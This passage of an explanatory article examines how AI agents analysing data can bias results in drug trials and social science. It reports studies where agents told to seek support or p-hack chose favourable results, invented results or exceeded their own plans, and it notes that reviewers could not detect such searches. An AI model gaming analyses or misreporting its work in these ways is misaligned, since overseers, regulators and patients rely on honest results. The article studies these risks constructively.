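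Agents tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare if they had an anti-immigration belief, and that it raises support if they had a pro-immigration belief. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposed views who had analysed the same survey. On coffee, the agents also tended to report effects in opposite directions, depending on their beliefs. The other two disputes are about whether an effect exists, and agents who believed it does reported larger effects than the sceptics.

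According to the logs, the two sides had nearly identical results after the first round. A gap opened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened again when the agents chose which model to report. At one point, two agents had nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and planned a model to remove them. Either response would look sensible in a published methods section.

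Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, so that there was no real relationship to find. This is the closest the study comes to a trial of a useless drug. The agents' beliefs still affected their findings, with a gap of 0.008 between the two sides, compared with 0.020 in the real data.

### What reviewers could see

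A reviewing agent built on a different model, GPT-5.4, then looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Another agent had already audited the reports and repaired faulty calculations. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40 reports, three reviewers to a report, without knowing that AI had written them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. Every report on which the AI and the human majority disagreed had passed the AI review.

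Reviewers saw a summary of the reported model, about as detailed as one in a journal article. They did not see the 99 models that the agent had fitted and dropped, so they could not detect a search. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. A pass therefore means roughly "no glaring error" and is weaker evidence of a correct analysis than the percentages suggest.

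More review doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same stock market data. The agents disagreed, mostly because of a few identifiable choices. For one hypothesis, 95% of the variation between agents came from whether they measured trading volume in dollars or in shares. Written peer review by AI left the disagreement almost unchanged. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents copied them.

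### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for the uncertainty that a p-value leaves out. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result this extreme. Their m-value (short for multiverse value) holds the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

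$$m = 2 \min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

For example, if 12 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the smaller tail is 1.2% and $m$ is 0.024. A low $m$ means the reported result is near the highest or lowest that acceptable analyses of the data can give.

It is hard to know what the other analyses would have given, because human researchers rarely record them. Miao and colleagues estimate this with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. They give agents supportive, opposed and neutral beliefs, log every model the agents fit, put each one through the AI review, and keep those that pass. For immigration, 4,392 of more than 6,000 analyses passed, at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% of their test statistics ranged from -5.3 to 2.9. Values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant, so the same data could support a significant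 finding of either sign.

They compared this distribution with 897 analyses reported by 42 human teams. If the teams had in effect drawn their analyses at random from the same distribution, 5% of the analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, which suggests that some teams selected their results, though it could also mean that human analysts make different choices from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never produced.

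A more basic limitation of the m-value is that it measures how unusual an analysis is, and an unusual analysis can be the right one. Suppose most agents ignore the fact that patients in the same hospital tend to resemble each other, and the AI reviewer accepts this. A statistician who accounts for it properly could then get a low m-value for a correct analysis. The m-value also depends on the agents, beliefs and prompts used to generate the distribution, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge. When they rebuilt the distribution with Codex instead of Claude Code, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This suggests that the choice between these agents matters little, but it is weaker evidence against errors that both agents share.

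Gao and Xiao's method comes closer to prespecification. One agent lists the choices that a published paper's question allows, and another discards the invalid ones and picks the appropriate significance test before any estimate exists. A third agent then runs all the remaining combinations, so an unwelcome result can't influence which choices count as valid. But neither method can restore the type I error rate of an analysis already picked for its result. Both are more useful for studies without a plan, where they can show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst. In a trial with a locked plan, a low m-value would mean only that the plan was unusual.

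### Whether a belief is enough

Two other studies suggest that a belief alone has less effect than Miao and colleagues found, and that instructing a model to find support has much more. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI tools slow down programmers, and whether people who watch more television news have more ideologically consistent views. All agents working on a question had the same estimand.

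The prompt varied across five versions. The first called the hypothesis implausible, the second described it neutrally, and the third called it plausible. The fourth told the agent to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking, which means searching for an analysis that gives a significant result. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the fifth prompt than under the first for television news, and 66 points higher for the programmers. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

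An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected a third of all runs for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to seek support and less than a quarter of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. The largest gap came from the programmer study. Although this was a randomised trial, the agents could still choose which data to exclude and which model to fit.

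Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. They then repeated the experiment with a prompt telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The agents changed their methods. Claude Code included more countries, for example, and Codex built more elaborate models, although 20 runs were too few to confirm any single change. Their average estimates barely moved. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3, but both increases could be due to chance.

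The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Miao and colleagues' on nearly the same data. Miao and colleagues required 100 models in ten rounds and compared the one model each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide how many models to run and averaged over all of them, which dilutes any effect of the final choice. They also compared one belief with no belief, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs. With 20 runs per condition, a real rise in support from 10% to 25% of runs would also be easy to miss. A belief probably has some influence, and more when the agent must search widely and choose one model to report.

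When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. The number for Codex rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the way it drew conclusions from them did. It cited a decision rule that it had written beforehand, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant, in the conclusions of ten ordinary runs but only two runs with the new instruction. A trial's plan therefore has to fix the rule for declaring success as well as the statistical model, as the plans of confirmatory trials normally do.

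The same study shows that a plan achieves little when its author is free to ignore it. Even in the ordinary runs, Claude Code always fitted more models than its written plan implied, on average 53 rather than 20. Human teams had also exceeded their plans, by a factor of 1.8. Codex kept to its plan on average, though individual runs varied widely.

In a company, the pressure would be less blatant than in these prompts, since a sponsor is unlikely to tell an agent to p-hack. But a manager who responds to each disappointing analysis by asking whether there is another defensible way to look at the data is gradually giving much the same instruction. Bertran and colleagues warn that such repeated encouragement can steer an agent substantially.

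### How much freedom a locked plan leaves

None of these studies tested a drug trial with a locked plan. Most of their data were observational, which gives analysts dozens of choices about which background variables to adjust for. In a randomised trial, adjustment mainly affects precision, and the protocol has already settled the endpoint, the length of follow-up and who enrols. The 34 to 66 points therefore probably overstate what an agent could do to a well-planned trial, though nobody has measured by how much.

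Bertran and colleagues came closest to such a test. They gave agents one human team's documented analysis from the red card study and let them deviate where they thought it justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team had left undocumented didn't change the conclusion. This is encouraging, but it covers only one analysis of one particularly well-known dataset.

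Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce 72 estimates from a published paper using the description of its methods but not its code. Claude Code matched the direction and significance of 69% of the estimates, and Codex matched 78%. The agents missed some estimates partly because neither the article nor its supplement mentioned four choices about preparing the data, including how to handle the value 999,996 in the income column, which meant that the person had not answered.

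Most plans for drug trials are much more detailed than a methods section, but small gaps can matter when a result is close. In the heart failure trial with 291 patients per group, say that 84 placebo patients and 63 drug patients die or return to hospital. Ten other patients, all taking the drug, leave the trial early without an event, and nobody knows what happened to them afterwards. The plan calls for a chi-squared test, a standard comparison of percentages, and "appropriate handling of missing outcomes". R's standard function for this test applies a small adjustment, the continuity correction, unless the analyst turns it off. Four analyses fit the plan:

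| The ten missing patients | p-value without correction | p-value with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as having no event | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| Left out | 0.078 | 0.095 |

Only one of the four is a success, and an agent that can see the treatment groups would find it in seconds. The remedy is to test the finished program on the real data with scrambled group labels, then lock it along with the plan. After that, almost the only choice left is how to deal with events the program can't handle.

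AI could improve this kind of locking. A sponsor could ask 20 agents to write the analysis program separately from the same plan and run each program on the scrambled data. Wherever the p-values differ, the plan is ambiguous, and the statisticians can fix the wording before anyone unblinds the trial. Bertran and colleagues suggest a similar stress test for published findings. But agreement among agents would not prove that the plan is clear, because they may all fill a gap in the same way. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents explored a narrower range of choices than human researchers had.

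### An agent that runs a locked plan

An agent can comply with prespecification if it makes its analysis choices before it sees the outcome data. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a framework for brain imaging research in which a language model turns a research question into a structured analysis plan. The plan fixes the outcome, the variables to adjust for, the correction for multiple tests and the criteria for replication. Before anyone reads the outcome data, the system computes a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short identifier that changes if any character of the plan changes. Ordinary code then produces every number, and five fixed checks determine whether the agent may report the claim as supported.

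The hash proves that the plan has not changed since a certain point, but not that its author was unaware of the data then. This is a concern with public datasets because the model may have been trained on the published findings. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recited the known result of the red card study instead of analysing the data. A new drug trial doesn't have this problem because there are no results yet for a model to have learned.

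*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies the idea closer to drug regulation, in bioequivalence studies. These studies check whether two versions of a drug, such as a generic and the original, deliver nearly the same amount of the active ingredient to the blood. The paper's AI agent uses a language model to choose which command to run next, but a fixed configuration determines every setting that could change the decision on bioequivalence. Every permitted sequence of commands ends either in the decision that the statistical tools compute or in a referral to a human.

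This satisfies the definition, with one weak point. If the agent can refer a study to a human after seeing a result, it could refer failures more often than successes, and the human would then choose an analysis knowing that the planned one had failed. The agent should therefore refer studies only for reasons it can check without knowing the result, such as missing records or an unexpected study design.

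### Trials that change on purpose

Some trials change midway and still count as fully prespecified. The ICH's draft guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2025), defines an adaptive design as one that allows prospectively planned changes based on an interim analysis of the trial's own data. Under the draft, the protocol must describe the possible changes before the trial begins. Sponsors should specify the number and timing of interim analyses, what may change, the rule they expect to follow, and the statistical methods for the final result. A trial falls outside the definition if a monitoring committee proposes an amendment because of unexpected interim results.

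Every look at the data is another chance of a false positive. A trial that tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has a type I error rate of about 14%. According to the draft, enlarging a trial because of its interim effect and then analysing it in the ordinary way can more than double the type I error rate. Stopping early for success also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because trials stop when the results happen to look extreme.

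The draft nevertheless allows sponsors some judgement. In its example, a sponsor plans to choose between two doses according to how well they work, but the interim data show similar efficacy and an unexpected safety problem at the higher dose. FDA recommends methods that stay valid if the sponsor then departs from the planned rule. A common type calculates one p-value from the patients before the change and another from those after it, then combines them using a formula and weights fixed in the protocol at the start. Because the later patients' data did not influence the choice of dose, the combined test keeps its error rate whatever the reason for the choice, provided it also corrects for testing two doses.

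An agent could therefore weigh the interim data and recommend a dose without following a fixed rule, and the trial could still control type I error. But the agent could not choose a new endpoint, change the weights or decide at the end to test the pooled data in the ordinary way. It also should not share the interim results, because investigators who learn them may recruit and treat patients differently. An agent with access to those results should have no connection to any agent that helps run the trial.

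E20 was apparently still a draft in mid-2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists only one final guideline from that meeting, on good clinical practice, and the next meeting was due in November. Companies have objected that the draft would require sponsors to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Some extra justification seems reasonable, because each planned change adds another place for the analysis to go wrong.

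### A real flaw found after unblinding

The hardest case is when an agent checks a trial after unblinding and finds a genuine mistake. It matters whether the mistake is in the program or in the plan. Suppose the plan says to adjust for kidney function at the start of the trial, and the program treats 999, the code for a missing value, as a real reading. Correcting the program makes it follow the plan. But the team must then either drop those patients or fill in an estimated value, and if the plan doesn't specify which, someone will have to choose after seeing the results.

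A mistake in the plan is harder to correct after unblinding. Suppose the plan counts only readmissions to the hospitals in the trial, and the agent then discovers that a fifth of readmissions happened elsewhere. Counting them all would be better science, but the team can no longer choose this analysis without knowing roughly how it will change the result. The usual solution is to keep the planned analysis as the primary one, report the corrected analysis beside it with the date and reason for the change, and let regulators judge how much weight the correction deserves.

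Correcting a flaw after seeing the results can raise the type I error rate, even when the flaw is real, because teams look harder for flaws when a trial fails. If a team reports whichever succeeds of the original and the corrected analysis, and the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.9, the rate rises from 5% to about 7%. If the team can choose among 20 such analyses, the rate reaches 15%. Agents make this more likely because they don't tire of looking for flaws, and almost any large trial has some.

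An agent's tirelessness is also useful before unblinding, when it can search for flaws in the plan, the program and the data with the group labels scrambled. The team can then fix whatever it finds without biasing the result. If a problem still comes to light after unblinding, the team can give a second agent the same material with scrambled labels and see whether it reports the problem too. If it does, the flaw could have been found without seeing the results. The team may still have chosen to correct that flaw and ignore others because of how the correction changed the p-value, so it should run and report the corrections for all of them.

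## Statistical correctness and independent checking

Even a prespecified, correctly programmed analysis can produce a wrong p-value. A statistical test is valid if its assumptions fit the data well enough to keep the type I error rate at or below the intended 5%.

Suppose a trial of a hygiene programme randomises 30 hospital wards, 15 to the programme and 15 to usual care, and counts infections among 20 patients on each ward. The locked plan calls for a chi-squared test on all 600 patients. That test assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients on the same ward share nurses, air and bathrooms. If their outcomes have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the difference between the groups is $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$ times what the test assumes. The type I error rate is then about 16%, even though the code runs without a warning and follows the plan exactly.

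### Choosing the test

P-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *Fisher-R1* in August 2026, tests whether AI agents avoid this kind of mistake. In one task, agents must determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, the share of the sample that consists of cancer cells. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected a few samples with extreme values but fitted a linear regression anyway, and it reported a highly significant association that came from those samples. Spearman's test, which limits the influence of extreme values by replacing each value with its rank, shows no significant association. GPT-5.4's code ran and its report read well, so a reader who checked only those things would have accepted a false finding.

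P-Bench has 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each gives the agent a question, a dataset and a description of the variables, but no method. The agent writes R code and reports a p-value and whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The answer keys come from published studies with public data and from biostatistics teaching materials at Vanderbilt University. The researchers reran each original analysis, or rebuilt it from the paper's methods section, and discarded any they could not reproduce. They took the reference p-values from the logs of these runs, and reviewers with statistical training audited every task.

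Some of the datasets contain traps, including outliers, clustered observations such as patients on the same ward, and groups with unequal variance. The ordinary t-test gives too many false positives if the smaller group varies more. The 222 hard tasks either have deliberately damaged data or need a method with more assumptions to check, such as Cox regression, the usual model for the time until an event.

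The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model got right in a single attempt, averaged over three runs. The number after a model's name, such as 14B, is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: decision and p-value | Hard: decision | Hard: decision and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
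| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1 | 26.3 | 37.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 76.9 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| DataMind-14B | 69.0 | 39.6 | 48.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

With only two possible decisions, random guessing would get about 50% right, and GPT-5.4 did little better on the hard tasks. The stricter score also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.03, for example, values from about 0.008 to 0.05 count.

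The stricter score probably understates how often the models' analyses were valid, because the answer key records one analysis where several may be defensible. In one task, on hospital deaths among 9,105 seriously ill patients, the reference analysis uses only 5,732 of them after filtering and handling missing values. An agent that estimated the missing values instead might do a better analysis but lose the point. The true rate of valid analyses therefore probably lies between the two scores, which are far apart for GPT-5.4 on hard tasks.

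The Fisher-R1 agent is a pair of small open models trained on 8,642 invented datasets with known correct analyses. The models first imitated 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then practised by trial and error, with 90% of the reward for a p-value close to the correct one and 10% for the right decision. On the strict score, the larger model, which has 14 billion parameters, rose from 41.4% to 64.2% on easy tasks and from 23.7% to 33.0% on hard ones. It then matched or slightly outperformed GPT-5.4.

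Less of the gain came from better statistical judgement than it appears. In one run of the smaller version over all 425 tasks, training cut the share of attempts that failed for operational reasons, such as never producing a usable answer, from 43.5% to 8.5%. Errors in choosing the method fell only from 11.8% to 6.8%, and the trained model still succeeded on only 23.1% of attempts at tasks with damaged data. The researchers found no case in which it chose the right patients, statistical model and settings but got the wrong p-value. The remaining errors were in these choices, which in a drug trial should be caught in the analysis plan.

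*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with 404 questions on 18 statistical topics. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%. Every model did worse at choosing and running a function from a software toolkit than at answering questions about statistics. Zhu and colleagues also examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and another model got right. Three-quarters of the errors were statistical, such as running an outlier detector where the question needed a test of variances, or misreading a p-value, and the rest were in software use.

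These scores are dated. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and stronger models have followed that appear to have no published P-Bench results. Scores on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that large cancer and heart trials depend on, give some idea of how fast models are improving. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 5 of StatABench's 20 survival questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered 16. The software around a model also affects its score. DeepSeek-V3's score on the practical questions rose from 54% to 85% when Zhu and colleagues ran it in CrewAI, a framework that coordinates several agents. Current models in a good setup would probably do much better on P-Bench, though possibly not on the cases where GPT-5.4 identified the problem but didn't act on it.

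The benchmarks are also harder than much of the work in a confirmatory trial, where the plan already names the test and a model only has to program it. They are more relevant to a team with no statistician that asks a model to write the plan, because prespecification would then commit the team to any mistake the model made.

### Two programmers or one model twice

Drug companies already assume that any one programmer will make mistakes, so they use independent double programming for important results. One programmer writes the analysis from the plan, a second writes it again without seeing the first program, and a computer compares the two sets of results. If a number differs, the programmers find out why. Many companies reserve this for the main endpoints because it doubles the work. They check the remaining tables by reading them.

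An AI model could write the second program at almost no cost, which would make double programming affordable for every table in a trial. The risk comes when a model writes both. Suppose each program has a 5% chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, both programs are wrong 0.25% of the time. If 60% of errors have a common cause that affects both programs, the chance is

$$0.05 \times 0.6 + (0.05 \times 0.4)^2 \approx 0.03$$

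or about 3%, twelve times higher. The real difference is larger still. Two programmers who make unrelated mistakes will usually get different wrong numbers, and the comparison will flag them. Two programs with the same mistake agree, so nearly all of the 3% goes unnoticed.

For example, a plan may define a patient's baseline as the last measurement before the first dose, but some patients may have had a blood test on the day of that dose with no time recorded. Two copies of one model will probably make the same guess about those patients. Two people might too, and human teams don't reach the ideal of 0.25% either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

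*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was geometric. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

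Their counts also give a rough estimate of how much comparing two programs would help. Of the 48 programs, 21 had a fault, so a company that picked one at random would have a 44% chance of getting a faulty one. Those 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so a comparison would probably show nothing wrong. A company that picked two programs at random and compared them on enough inputs would therefore miss a fault about 11% of the time. That is much lower than 44%, but it would be close to zero if the faults were unrelated. Using programs from different agents helped only a little. When both programs were faulty, their failures matched exactly in 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same agent.

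*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that using different models improves reliability more than changing the instructions to one model. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and groups of five programs voted on the answer. Groups from a single model achieved 24% of the reliability gain expected from independent programs, and groups from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. Programs also failed together more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows. Trials have many edge cases, such as a patient who dies on the day of randomisation.

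It is less clear whether shared errors will fade as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. (This is not the 60% in the calculation above, which is the share of all errors with a common cause.) The two studies used different tasks and measures. Nogueira and colleagues' study, which tested code, is closer to double programming but included only twelve models.

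Asking a model to reread its own program is a weaker check than having another model write a new program. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) cites evidence that models become less accurate when they correct their own answers without outside feedback. A second reading is still useful, since in the same paper, separate reviews by one model shared only 52.2% of their findings. A sensible arrangement is for a person to write one program and a model the other, with neither seeing the other's code. If models have to write both programs, the models should come from different developers.

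None of these checks would catch the error in the ward trial, because both programmers would run the specified chi-squared test on 600 patients and get the same p-value. Simulation can catch it, because it tests whether the analysis is valid. An agent simulates 10,000 trials in which the programme has no effect, runs the planned analysis on each and counts the p-values below 5%. For a valid test, the share should be between about 4.6% and 5.4%. For the ward trial's test, it would be near 16%. This used to take a statistician days and now takes an agent minutes, so there is little excuse for skipping it. However, if the agent does not account for the similarity between patients on the same ward, it will simulate 600 unrelated patients and the wrong test will pass. The statistician should therefore decide what the simulated patients look like and leave only the coding to the agent.

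### Models that read and code that calculates

A large trial produces hundreds of tables, figures and listings, and their numbers have to agree. If one table lists 212 patients in the drug group and another calculates a percentage out of 210, someone has to notice the discrepancy. Such errors do get through. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) cites corrections to arithmetic, denominators and subgroups in documents for FDA's cancer drug advisory committee.

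PROVE uses language models only to read the tables, for example to recognise that a row labelled "any adverse event" in one table means the same as "patients with at least one side effect" in another. Ordinary code then recalculates percentages, compares related tables, and tests whether, for instance, the count for one type of side effect exceeds the count for the broader category that contains it. Each finding links to the table cell and the rule behind it, and a company can switch the language model off.

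Lu and colleagues invented ten lung cancer trials, from raw patient data to finished tables, and planted 15 errors in a copy of each. With standard row labels, PROVE found every error and raised no false alarms, with or without a language model. After the researchers reworded the labels, the best version without a language model found 58.8% of the errors. PROVE with GPT-5.2 found 99.3%, missing one error, and again raised no false alarms. Seven biostatisticians each checked one trial without AI, taking between 15 minutes and an hour. They found 46.7% of the errors, and only about half of the problems they flagged were planted ones.

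The comparison with people is unfair in two ways, as Lu and colleagues largely acknowledge. An hour is much less than a company would spend on a real submission. The researchers also planted only the kinds of errors that PROVE has rules for, so its 99.3% detection rate doesn't cover the other errors found in real trials. The results still support a narrower, useful conclusion that once a rule exists, differences in wording no longer stop the software from applying it.

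PROVE also checks whether numbers are consistent, but consistent numbers can still be invalid. The ward trial's tables would pass because the p-value matches the test statistic, the percentages match the counts, and no rule checks whether patients shared a ward. A company could add such a rule, but only if someone thought of the problem first.

### Models as reviewers of plans and reports

A statistical reviewer's job is to spot problems, and researchers have begun to try models in that role. Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, gave GPT-4o the protocols and analysis plans of 15 trials, with a median of 178 pages, and asked it to judge the plans against the ICH E9 guideline. GPT-4o correctly identified the disease, treatment and comparison group in all 15 trials and the sample size in 14.

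Its errors were of a kind that matters in a review. For one cancer trial, it relied on an outdated version of the plan and reported that an independent committee would judge whether tumours had shrunk, whereas the current version gave that task to the investigators. For an HIV vaccine trial, it described a two-sided test where the plan specified a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. It found no problem of multiple testing in a tuberculosis trial with nine arms. That may be defensible in an early trial that aims to estimate effects, but Shin and colleagues count the lack of any guidance on multiple testing there as an inconsistency.

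ChatGPT and Grok, a rival model, graded the reviews. ChatGPT gave its own work 95% for clinical interpretability and Grok gave it 53%, so these grades are weak evidence of quality. The choice of trials is a bigger limitation. All 15 protocols came from trials that had gone ahead, so the study could show whether GPT-4o describes a reasonable plan correctly, but little about whether it would spot a bad one. Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, later gave GPT-4o the relevant passages of E9 and its addendum. GPT-4o's assessment agreed with a manual review, but this part of the study covered only one trial.

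Models also disagree about how completely finished trials have been reported. CONSORT is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the assignment of patients was concealed and how many dropped out. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compares three models' scores for the same 20 immunology trials on the checklist's 37 items. The average score was 80.8% from GPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A journal that required 90% would have accepted five of the 20 papers on GPT-4o's scores and none on the other models' scores. On individual items, agreement between pairs of models, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

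The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper stated its objectives and nearly as well on whether it described its main statistical methods. They disagreed most on whether the paper explained why the trial ended. This may be partly because any item a model considered not applicable was scored zero. If a trial ended as planned, one model could call the item irrelevant and another could call it satisfied, and their scores would differ by a full point. Trained people also disagree on items that need judgement. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite agreement of 0.53 between two human reviewers on whether a trial had concealed its assignments. They had no human scores for these 20 trials, so it is unknown which model was most accurate.

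A high CONSORT score would not establish that the statistics are correct, because a paper can clearly describe an invalid test. To find out whether a model can catch such errors, researchers could take sound analysis plans, plant known flaws in some of them, and count how many flaws the model finds and how many it invents. In a similar test, human peer reviewers found on average three of the nine major errors planted in trial manuscripts, according to a study that Tsybulnik and colleagues cite. Shin and colleagues' 15 plans would be suitable for testing a model, and a chi-squared test that ignores hospital wards would be a good first flaw to plant.

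## Reproducibility: whether the same data give the same answer

Rerunning an analysis is the simplest check on it. The same data and program should give the same answer. A program written by a model passes this check about as easily as one written by a person. But when the data include a model's own readings, the answer can change from one run to the next.

### Reproducibility, robustness and replication

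People use "reproducibility" to mean several different things. A result is computationally reproducible if repeating the same analysis on the same data gives the same result. It is robust if it holds up under other defensible analyses of those data. It replicates if it appears again in new data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes computational reproducibility as a minimal but necessary test, which seems right. A wrong analysis can pass it every time, as the chi-squared test in the ward trial would.

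Research on hormone therapy after the menopause produced a finding that looked robust but failed to replicate. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, found roughly 40% less heart disease among women taking hormones, and the finding held up after longer follow-up and adjustment for smoking, weight and other risks. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo, and in 2002 it reported a 29% higher rate of heart disease with the hormones. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, comparing women who started hormones with similar women who didn't, and came much closer to the trial's result. The earlier checks had covered only the alternative analyses that researchers had thought to try.

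Regulators come closest to requiring all three. A company seeking approval in the US submits patient-level data and analysis programs, so FDA statisticians can rerun the analyses. E9 asks sponsors to check whether their conclusions survive reasonable changes in assumptions. The old default of two trials required replication, and the option of one trial plus confirmatory evidence relaxes that requirement. Journals and funders mostly ask for the means to reproduce a result. Leading medical journals require a trial report to state whether the authors will share their data, but they can decline. Few journals rerun an analysis before publishing it. Since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing data.

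### Why a model's answer changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. This random draw, called sampling, is why a chatbot words its answer differently each time. Some services let users set the "temperature" to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. Identical input should then give identical output, but often it doesn't.

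Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem mainly to batching, rather than to processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

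Engineers asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Both versions of the birthplace are correct, but every token becomes input for the next one, so a tiny early difference can grow. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The number and type of processors also affect the output. A cloud service may send identical requests to different hardware, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification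 Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of clinical notes.

Providers can also change a hosted model. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, researchers gave GPT-4 the same interviews from a heart trial on three dates. Its agreement with experts was 87.5% in September 2023, 83.4% in January 2024 and 87.3% in April 2025. Its specificity, the share of patients without an event whom it correctly cleared, went from 90.8% to 80.8% to 97.5%. Agreement was almost the same on the first and last dates, even though specificity was 6.7 percentage points higher on the last.

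### How much answers vary now

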